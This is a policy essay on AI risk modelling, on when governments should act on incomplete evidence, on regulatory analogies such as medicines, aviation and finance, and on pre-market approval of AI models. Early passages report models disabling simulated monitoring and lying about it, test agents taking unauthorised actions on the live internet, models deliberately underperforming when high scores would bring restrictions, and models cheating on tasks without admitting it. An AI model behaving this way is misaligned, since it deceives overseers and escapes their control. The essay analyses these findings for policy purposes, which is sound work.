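Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for humans to lose control of an AI system. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. However, the systems that Bengio and colleagues reviewed could not work reliably on long tasks or complete key steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks.

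Later tests provide more evidence about the second condition. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with something the target relies on, such as software.

AISI had also seen unauthorised actions outside a simulation. Over four days in July 2026, AI agents in one of its cyber tests targeted real people and organisations. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two tasks. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm.

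AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the count does not measure how often the public versions would do this. AISI could also still stop the agents, which makes this far milder than the scenarios Bengio and colleagues describe. But AISI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July, three days after the activity began. A risk model should therefore include the chance that supervisors notice too late.

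### Forecasts and their record

Tests cannot measure some of the steps, such as how many criminals will want to use a model, so analysts ask experts for forecasts. Experts can easily overrate dangers that are recent or vivid. Touzet and colleagues recommend training the experts to estimate probabilities and choosing panel members with varied backgrounds.

If a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Forecasts about AI capabilities can build up such a record fairly quickly. AISI's two estimates of the rate of progress were both too low for the models that followed, although two models are too few to establish a new trend.

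Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from any of them would be at most 15%, so five years without one would be evidence against the panel's forecasts. But the risks are probably not independent, since one very capable model could increase several of them at once. The panel's figures also leave out new safeguards. If governments or developers introduce some, five years without a catastrophe could mean that the forecasts were too high or that the safeguards worked.

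Experts are especially divided over loss of control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Averaging the experts' estimates would hide those differences, as it did in the malware study.

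### Objections to risk modelling

Murray and colleagues accept that the lack of historical data makes their risk models hard to validate, but point out that even an absence of attacks is informative. If there have been no biological attacks in recent years, the annual risk over that period is unlikely to have been very high. As with Waymo's lack of fatal crashes, this sets only a weak limit on the risk, and it is little help in estimating the risk in future years, when more capable AI models will be available.

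Analysts can start from expert judgement and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose experts think that 20% of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals will harm patients, and an analyst treats this estimate as equivalent to ten observed attacks, two of which harmed patients. Twenty real attacks follow, and one harms patients. The combined record is three harmful attacks out of 30, so the estimate falls to 10%. The weight given to the experts' estimate is also a judgement, but it will matter less as real cases accumulate.

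Murray and colleagues also argue that a number is easier to prove wrong than a vague warning. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modellers know to look for a mistake. A warning that AI will "significantly" increase damage gives them no such test. Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise.

Harms are also harder to estimate when the steps leading to them depend on each other. Attackers learn from failure, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Bayesian networks can represent such links, but the analyst has to choose which ones to include, and that choice is hard to check with little data.

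Models may also behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions, and such scores would understate the risk. Cheating can instead make scores too high. In AISI's tests, cheating means taking actions outside the rules of a task. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

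Murray and colleagues recommend combining tests that have different weaknesses. An analyst could compare a model's score with an uplift study and with a record of what the model did during the test. This should catch many simple cases of cheating. It would work less well against a model that could recognise all the tests and change its behaviour in each, because the results would share the same flaw. Researchers are developing tests for such behaviour, but Bengio and colleagues report that early methods reduce the behaviour without eliminating it.

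The hardest objection to answer is that estimates leave out scenarios nobody has thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues try to miss fewer of them by systematically going through a model's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and asking what harm each could cause. They also recommend leaving a generous margin for dangers that remain unknown, though no data can show how large it should be.

Murray and colleagues build their cyber scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then model a representative selection. This approach works for crimes that someone intends to commit, but it could easily miss a case like AISI's in July, in which the targets were real but no human attacker had chosen them.

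## When should governments act on incomplete evidence?

Governments have the strongest case for acting on incomplete evidence when the harm would be permanent and the rule is cheap or easy to withdraw. AI hazards vary in both respects, so no single standard of proof suits all of them.

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". An early rule may prove useless but hard to remove, while one delayed until the data are conclusive may come after the harm. According to the previous edition of their report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a sudden leap in capabilities could even make it impossible to limit the damage.

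AI makes this dilemma worse. Developers hold much of the evidence, and laws take years to pass while models improve from month to month. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers have since improved models by letting them use more computing power to answer questions, so the amount used in training has become a poorer guide to what a model can do.

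### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help criminals steal from banks. Experts think there is a 20% chance that it would, adding £60 million a year in thefts. A safeguard would prevent these thefts but also block some legitimate uses, at a cost of £30 million over the model's lifetime. The government can require the safeguard now, wait a year to see whether thefts rise, or pay £3 million for a two-month study.

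If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can add the safeguard at any time. The costs, in millions of pounds, are:

| Choice | Model is dangerous (20%) | Model is harmless (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require the safeguard now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait a year | 60 + 30 = 90 | 0 | 18 |
| Study first | 3 + 10 + 30 = 43 | 3 | 11 |

The study is the best choice. It usually saves the cost of a needless safeguard, and if the model is dangerous, the government acts after only two months of thefts, which cost £10 million.

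Now suppose the developer releases the model's weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, so a later safeguard would not stop the thefts, which would continue for ten years. The government could also delay the release during the study, which would cost legitimate users £5 million.

| Choice | Model is dangerous (20%) | Model is harmless (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
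| Require the safeguard before release | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait a year | 600 | 0 | 120 |
| Study while the release goes ahead | 3 + 600 = 603 | 3 | 123 |
| Delay the release and study | 3 + 5 + 30 = 38 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 14 |

A study without a delay now wastes money, because the government can't use the result. The government also needs less evidence to act when harm is irreversible. Requiring the safeguard at once beats waiting only if the chance of danger is above one in three for the first model, but above one in twenty for the downloadable model.

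These figures assume that the study is always right, but current tests of AI models can miss dangerous capabilities. If the study misses a dangerous model a quarter of the time, its expected cost for the first model rises only from £11 million to £13.5 million, and it remains the best choice. For the downloadable model, the cost of delaying and studying rises from £14 million to £42.5 million, so the government should require the safeguard without waiting for a study.

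The tables also assume that the safeguard works, that users can't remove it, and that experts can give a meaningful probability. People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about whether experts can do this.

### Precaution, proof and marginal risk

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle suits the downloadable model well, but critics doubt that it can guide policy on more speculative dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. Without a probability, it is hard to judge how much a precaution is worth, and the principle could justify blocking almost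 any new technology.

Others want evidence of harm before governments act. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, partly because they saw little scientific evidence of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Waiting is reasonable when early harms are small and repairable, but it works badly for rare disasters. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

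Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until researchers understand how much risk AI adds compared with existing computer systems. This test helps governments avoid blaming AI for old dangers. But it is a very demanding condition for acting at all, because any estimate of future added risk is partly speculative. The test seems more useful for deciding what a rule should cover than when to act.

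*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on marginal risk, but it recommends that governments use policy to produce the missing evidence. Its proposals include public disclosure by developers, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for outside researchers. In terms of the tables, such rules make studies cheaper and more reliable.

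A government can also decide in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does.

### The case against demanding too much evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that had led to it. Researchers can also test for openly racist statements more easily than they can detect subtler bias in how a model describes people. Many academic researchers have also received money from the companies that regulation would affect.

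Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels supply information.

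They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine as of February 2025. The UK and the US had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

Without such rules, companies have a reason not to examine their own products closely. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about written records of product dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. A duty to document risks would make it harder for companies to avoid creating those records.

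Opponents reply that the 15 measures would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. Their answer about stricter rules is convincing, but their answer about the burden depends on the measure. Registering a model may take only some paperwork, but Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US system for mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to be larger. The distinction between rules on process and rules on substance can also be unclear, since requiring developers to finish a risk assessment before release may delay the release.

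Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from such a call, but it does not show that every call for evidence is insincere. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy for not listing the company ties of five of its 17 authors. Several of the 17 later worked on the California Report, which recommends many of the same disclosure measures as Casper and colleagues. The two groups now seem to disagree mainly about how much evidence stricter rules should require.

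### Three histories in the California Report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to propose a better approach. According to the office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, their task included an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. Their working group published its report in June 2025 and drew much of its advice from the histories of tobacco, energy and the internet.

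**Tobacco.** Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General formally made the same link in 1964. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research but paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty. They also lobbied against strong warnings on cigarette packets, which from 1966 carried a single mild line. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with state governments for an estimated $200–240 billion, to be paid over 25 years.

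Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose what they know about risks and that outsiders should check it. The history of tobacco shows how much harm concealment can do, but disclosure might not have been enough. Independent scientists had established the danger of smoking by 1964 without the companies' files, and the warning was still weak. Smoking had already killed many people by then, so the case is more relevant to ignoring evidence than to acting without it.

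**Energy.** Climate change is a closer parallel, because forecasts came before most of the damage. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. Exxon later made internal projections of warming, 63–83% of which proved accurate, but publicly described such projections as speculative.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should have outsiders verify an industry's claims and should accept simulations as evidence. The history supports the use of simulations, at least where the science is sound. But AI risk models still depend heavily on expert judgement, whereas climate models rest on well-understood physics. The case for outside checks is weaker, because governments were slow to act even though academic projections already agreed with Exxon's.

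The internet's first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program, now called the Morris worm, that spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of connected machines within a day. Many security weaknesses remained when the network became commercial.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that safety should be part of the design from the start because early choices are hard to reverse. Insecure designs have lasted for decades, but it is less clear that governments could have written a better rule at the time. The worm spread through bugs in particular programs and weak passwords, so safer protocols might not have stopped it. A bad early rule could also last as long as an insecure design.

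In all three cases the danger proved real. The report has no detailed case in which the feared harm never occurred or an early rule did lasting damage, so it cannot show how often early action is worthwhile. Its shorter examples, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, are all successes. Seat belts save more than 8,900 lives a year in the US, but regulators had nearly a decade of experience with the modern belt before requiring it in 1968, and few AI safeguards have a similar record.

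### What reached SB 53

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report. The final text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) contains about half of the report's main recommendations and weakens or omits the rest.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk |
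| Disclose sources of training data and how people use models | Leaves this out, though another California law covers training data |
| Have outsiders assess risks | Requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors, but not to hire any |
| Protect independent researchers who test models | Leaves this out |
| Protect whistleblowers | Covers employees who work on the most serious safety risks, but not contractors |
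| Collect incident reports from developers and the public | Requires developers to report a narrow set of incidents, and lets the public report them too |
| Avoid relying only on training compute or company size | Uses both, but requires a yearly review of the definitions |

An earlier version of the law would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement after opponents objected. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. According to the Office of Governor Newsom (2025), the working group's leaders said the law moved California towards their principle of "trust but verify". Without audits or protection for outside researchers, the law improves disclosure much more than verification.

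The law also includes a simple test of marginal risk. It excludes dangers from information that people could find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. A developer therefore can't use its previous model as the baseline. It is too early to judge the law's effect on safety, and the state's first summary of incident reports is not due until 2027.

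### Do long-term dangers crowd out present harms?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Some critics argue that focusing on such extreme dangers neglects people whom AI already harms. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a similar view from the UK House of Lords and adds that wealthy countries' fears about human extinction can obscure harm in poorer ones.

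Part of this argument concerns what the public worries about. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this part in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. All three ran in the US, and the second also ran in the UK. In each experiment, one group read five news items about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause different outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes would be. The third experiment asked for all three ratings.

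Items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses.

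One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which was larger, found a non-significant increase of 0.11 points. All groups in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

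The experiments are fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. They do not show the effect of years of news coverage. They are also weak evidence about budgets and laws, because participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a regulator with one team of investigators has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

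The evidence is mixed on whether attention to extreme risks draws governments away from present harms. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy when it narrowed its scope in 2026. But California has passed laws on training data and watermarks for AI-generated content as well as SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks. A better test would compare spending, staff and new laws on present harms before and after governments took up extreme risks, and estimate what would have happened if they had not.

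### Measures that serve both concerns

Some measures reduce both present harms and extreme risks. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering training data kept models from learning about biological threats, and other research in which it kept them from being able to generate sexual images of children. Better computer security would protect hospitals and banks from criminals, whether or not they use AI. At the bank with the payment agent, a cap on payments to new recipients would limit both everyday thefts and the damage from a simultaneous attack on fifty banks.

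Incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers could also serve both purposes, but only if the law defines harm broadly enough. SB 53's whistleblower rules mainly protect reports about catastrophic risks and violations of the Act, so they would offer little protection to an employee who reports that a model discriminates against loan applicants.

Other work, such as a laboratory study of biological misuse or an audit of a credit-scoring model for bias, serves only one concern. Governments still have to divide their money and specialist staff between the two concerns.

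## How can one tell whether another sector's rules would suit AI?

A rule from another sector is likely to suit AI if the conditions that make it work there also hold for AI. Approving medicines before sale works fairly well, for example, because trials can reveal many of a drug's dangers and the drug stays the same afterwards. Six questions can help a government check such conditions:

1. Can anyone measure the danger before use? If not, a regulator that approves a product is partly guessing.
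2. Does the product stay the same after approval? If it changes, the original tests may no longer apply.
3. Is harm visible and traceable to its source? Otherwise regulators can't correct the fault and victims can't claim compensation.
4. Are there few firms to supervise? A small team of inspectors can visit every nuclear plant in a country, but not everyone who has downloaded a model.
5. Does the regulator have its own expertise? Without it, the regulator has to trust what companies tell it.
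6. Do firms gain from being safe? A company that loses customers after an accident has its own reasons to prevent one. If outsiders bear the harm, the regulator has to supply the incentive.

Different rules depend on different conditions, so a rule can suit AI without a "yes" to all six questions. Suppose a financial regulator wants to approve payment agents, like the one at the invented bank, before banks can use them. The regulator would have to measure how often an agent obeys forged invoices, and the result may hold only until the supplier updates the model. A duty to report fraudulent payments would still work after an update, because it depends mainly on whether the bank can recognise a fraudulent payment and trace it to the agent. The bank's records should usually allow this.

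### Where the questions come from

No single study uses this list. The questions combine concerns from four comparative studies, which chose their sectors in quite different ways.

Davies and Smakman (2024) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared how the UK regulates medicines, financial services and carbon emissions in *New rules?*. The institute commissioned specialists to write a case study of each sector, and the project included 28 interviews and three roundtables. Its main finding is that regulators need independence, funding and legal powers, and should monitor products before and after release.

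Several of the six questions reflect features of AI that Davies and Smakman describe: models change as developers update them, it is often unclear which company in a supply chain caused a harm, and a few large firms dominate the market. Much of Davies and Smakman's evidence is expert opinion, and they acknowledge that three sectors can give only a partial picture.

The question about expertise draws on *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* by Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued that earlier case studies had mostly been picked by intuition, so they searched US federal agencies systematically. They scored agencies on the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, and their fines on large companies. They also counted how often the rules used terms for assessing risk and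 uncertainty.

The Environmental Protection Agency ranked first, scoring about twice as high as the second-placed Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The nuclear, drug and aviation regulators that people often suggest as models for AI were also in the top 5%, but lower down. Counting words is crude, however. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scored zero for uncertainty because its rules contained none of the search terms, although judging uncertain trial results is central to its work. Anderson-Samways and colleagues offer their ranking as a list of cases worth studying, not as a recommendation to copy the highest-ranked agencies.

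In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they stay within it. Behrens and Özcan found these roles reversed in AI, where developers mostly set their own limits and governments test models only when developers let them. California's SB 53 still lets large developers choose the limits in their safety frameworks.

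Behrens and Özcan selected only sectors with well-developed risk management. Their comparison can therefore show what these sectors' rules have in common, but not whether those shared features made the sectors safe. Testing that would require comparing them with sectors that have similar dangers but weaker rules.

The fourth study, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because a policy that would fail for AI can still serve as a warning. For example, the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology after the Second World War, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the reviewed works concludes that rival countries are unlikely to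 accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

### Five sectors compared

The answers below are broad judgements, some of which specialists would dispute. The percentiles for expertise come from Anderson-Samways and colleagues, who ranked US agencies by the share of staff with doctorates.

| Question | Medicines | Nuclear power | Aviation | Finance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
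| Can anyone measure the danger before use? | Largely, in clinical trials | Largely, with engineering models | Largely, with tests and failure estimates | Partly, with simulated crises | Partly; tests measure capabilities better than harm |
| Does the product stay the same? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, but manufacturers modify designs | No; banks' holdings change daily | No; developers update models and users add tools |
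| Is harm visible and traceable? | Often not | Usually, after a major accident | Usually | Losses are visible, but their causes may span many firms | Often not |
| Are there few firms? | Some very large ones, many small ones | Yes | Few makers of large aircraft, many airlines | A few giant banks, many smaller firms | Few developers, but many users and copies of open-weight models |
| Does the regulator have its own expertise? | Yes (99th percentile, for the FDA's parent department) | Yes (88th) | Yes, but it delegates work (no figure) | Yes (99th, for the Federal Reserve) | At a few public institutes, which often need developers' consent to test |
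| Do firms gain from being safe? | Partly; early approval also brings profit | Mostly; an accident can close a plant | Mostly, but competition can favour speed | Partly; others share the losses | Partly; outsiders bear much of the harm |

Frontier AI looks more like finance than like medicines or nuclear power. Banks change constantly, and their failures can harm people who never dealt with them. Before the 2008 crisis, US regulators trusted financial institutions to manage their own risks, and Behrens and Özcan argue that this gave the institutions too little reason to limit dangers to the wider system. A developer that releases a model useful to criminals similarly has too little reason to limit the harm to others.

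Financial supervisors have some agreed measures of danger, such as how much capital a bank holds to absorb losses, but AI regulators have far fewer. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear which limits would be appropriate for such systems and how to set them.

Established sectors also do poorly on some of these questions. Davies and Smakman cite an estimate that about 90% of harmful drug reactions in the UK go unreported. Drug regulation is still worth keeping, but its monitoring should improve. Likewise, a borrowed rule may still suit AI if it does poorly on one question, but it would need extra support in that area.

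### Regulators that must also promote growth

Governments often want regulators to help an industry grow as well as keep people safe. Davies and Smakman found that this can weaken protection. A 2021 law explicitly gave the UK medicines regulator the aim of creating a favourable environment for industry, and since 2023 the main financial regulators have had a secondary duty to promote the sector's international competitiveness. Some of the experts Davies and Smakman interviewed thought that pressure to approve medicines quickly might let drugs onto the market without enough scrutiny.

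Their main statistical evidence comes from a medical journal article, which reports that about two-thirds of drugs given faster reviews were no better than existing alternatives, and that such drugs had more safety problems and withdrawals. This suggests that faster reviews can cause harm, but it does not isolate the effect of a growth objective. Regulators also speed up reviews of drugs for patients who have no good treatment, and those drugs may be riskier to begin with.

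The UK medicines regulator also gets most of its money from industry fees, which some interviewees said gave companies leverage over it. A regulator's funding could therefore make it too lenient, whatever its legal objectives. The evidence is good enough to justify putting safety clearly first in an AI regulator's legal duties, but not to show how much a growth objective reduces protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

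Aviation does well on most of the six questions, so its failures can help show what the questions miss. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had certified the model in 2017.

In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to false sensor data and automatically pushed the planes into dives. Behrens and Özcan note that Boeing had not shared critical information about the system's risks with regulators or pilots.

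Congress requires the FAA, the US aviation regulator, to run a programme that delegates some certification work to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that Boeing employees did this work and that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general also found problems with the certification system, which the head of the FAA had told lawmakers "is not broken". The inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concludes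 that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but that its limitations led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. Stricter compliance with the existing rules might therefore not have prevented the crashes.

The 737 MAX case only partly supports Davies and Smakman's finding about growth. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five main factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest in delegated work, and Boeing's influence over its oversight. None of these is a legal duty to promote the industry. The crashes are better evidence that a regulator can get too close to a company in other ways, so removing growth from its objectives would not be enough to prevent this.

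The 737 MAX crashes also show limits to three of aviation's strengths. The MAX was the twelfth variation on an aircraft first certified in 1967, so a design that regulators treat as familiar can change a great deal over time. The FAA had its own experts, but their knowledge could not protect passengers when managers overruled them. Boeing had much to lose from a crash, but it was also rushing to compete with a new Airbus model.

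Frontier developers do much of the safety testing on their own models, often without a regulator that could refuse approval. If a government introduced certification but left most of the checking to developers' employees, it could easily recreate Boeing's conflict of interest. The government would need enough engineers to repeat important tests itself, and rules to stop managers from overruling those engineers without recording a reason.

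### The case against analogies

The choice of precedent can largely decide the conclusion. Someone who starts with nuclear power will probably find reasons for licences and inspections, while someone who starts with the early internet may find reasons to let companies experiment. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024) uses commercial aviation, biotechnology and the internet, and only aviation is also on Behrens and Özcan's list. The six questions make such selection easier to notice but don't prevent it, because an analyst can still choose which questions to emphasise.

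Hatz notes that researchers cannot observe how nuclear power would have developed under other rules, so they may credit a rule with a success that had another cause.

Other critics argue that AI is too different from other sectors to compare with them. A nuclear weapon is a narrow technology, while the same AI model can pay invoices, answer medical questions and help a criminal write malware. Software is also easier to copy and hide than a reactor, and private companies lead AI development. These differences make a single column for "frontier AI" misleading. The six questions are more useful for a particular application, such as the payment agent, whose losses are easy to count and whose bank already has a supervisor.

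The speed at which AI changes is harder to deal with. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that a new model can make risk calculations obsolete within months, so slow-changing industries such as nuclear power are poor sources of techniques. This is a strong argument against rules that depend on one test before release, but it matters less for rules such as whistleblower protection, which can stay the same while the models change.

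The article also points out that many AI risks involve an adversary, which the six questions leave out. Unlike metal fatigue, which does not adapt to an inspection schedule, fraudsters change their methods when a bank improves its filters. A rule that works against accidents may therefore work much less well against deliberate misuse, for which cybersecurity is a better source of ideas than aviation.

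### Borrowing one mechanism at a time

A government can avoid some of these problems by borrowing individual mechanisms instead of a whole regime. Hatz found several proposals that combine functions from different institutions, because no existing body is a good match for AI. One idea is to control advanced computer chips in a similar way to nuclear material. Chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, so they may be easier to monitor than software. But they are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controls on them cannot stop people from copying a model after its release.

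Other mechanisms can be borrowed even when the sectors are less alike. AI Frontiers describes how financial institutions make one person responsible for each type of risk and have these people meet regularly to discuss new threats. An AI developer could do the same for cyberattacks, discrimination and other dangers, no matter how quickly its models change.

A mechanism borrowed from another sector can also improve a poor answer to one of the six questions. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles customers' disputes with financial firms for free. Davies and Smakman suggest a similar service for AI, which could help individuals and show regulators where harm is occurring. It would help most with harms that people can recognise, such as a wrongly refused payment, but like surveys, it would probably miss the biased credit-scoring model.

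Rules can become less effective when governments copy them without the powers that support them. Drug companies supply trial data because regulators can otherwise keep their products off the market. After approval, regulators have less leverage. Davies and Smakman cite a study of cancer medicines in Europe in which companies failed to complete 47% of the required follow-up work on time. An AI regulator that required follow-up studies but could not suspend a model or fine its developer might get even less cooperation.

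## Should AI models need approval before release, as medicines do?

Governments have a good case for requiring approval of the few AI models that could cause severe and irreversible harm, but a weak case for treating every model like a new medicine. Pre-market approval bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has judged it safe. Tests of AI models reveal less than drug trials do, so a regulator would probably miss some dangerous models and block some harmless ones.

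### How a medicine reaches the market

Since 1938, US law has required proof that a drug is safe before it can be sold. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that Congress acted a year after a toxic medicine killed patients, including children. In 1962, after the tranquilliser thalidomide caused deaths and birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs work.

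A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Before testing it on people, the company must send the FDA its animal data, its study plan and an ethics board's approval. The trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so it is up to the FDA to find a reason to stop them.

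The company then runs three phases of trials. FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Show that the drug works and find rarer side effects | About 25–30% |

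On these figures, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases.

The company then applies for permission to sell the drug, and at this step the burden of proof is entirely on the company. According to *Refusal to approve an NDA* in the eCFR, the US government's online rulebook, the FDA may refuse a new drug application (NDA) because there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, without having to show that it is dangerous.

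The FDA traditionally wanted two large trials showing that a drug works. In February 2026 it made one trial, plus supporting evidence, the default, a change that senior FDA officials Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They calculate that a drug with no effect would pass one trial by chance about 250 times in 10,000, but two trials only about 6 times. They argue that better biological evidence now makes up for the missing trial, and that requiring only one saves years and $30–150 million. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

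After approval, companies have to report harmful reactions, and the FDA can require further studies. These checks matter because even phase 3 trials are too small to reveal every danger. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of 3,000 people taking the drug will have it.

Part of the burden moves to the FDA once a drug is on sale. Under eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*, the FDA usually has to make a finding and offer the company a hearing before withdrawing approval. It still only has to show that new evidence leaves the drug's safety unproven, not that the drug is harmful. The health secretary can suspend approval before the hearing if the drug poses an imminent hazard.

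AI developers in the US do not have to prove to a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it. A drug-style rule would require that proof, and any unresolved doubt about a model's safety would keep it off the market. Current tests leave many such doubts, so in a large share of cases, who bears the burden of proof would determine whether a model is released.

### The 2026 debate over an "FDA for AI"

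In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and gave access to only a few partner companies. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on such models. Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* quotes him as saying that companies would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

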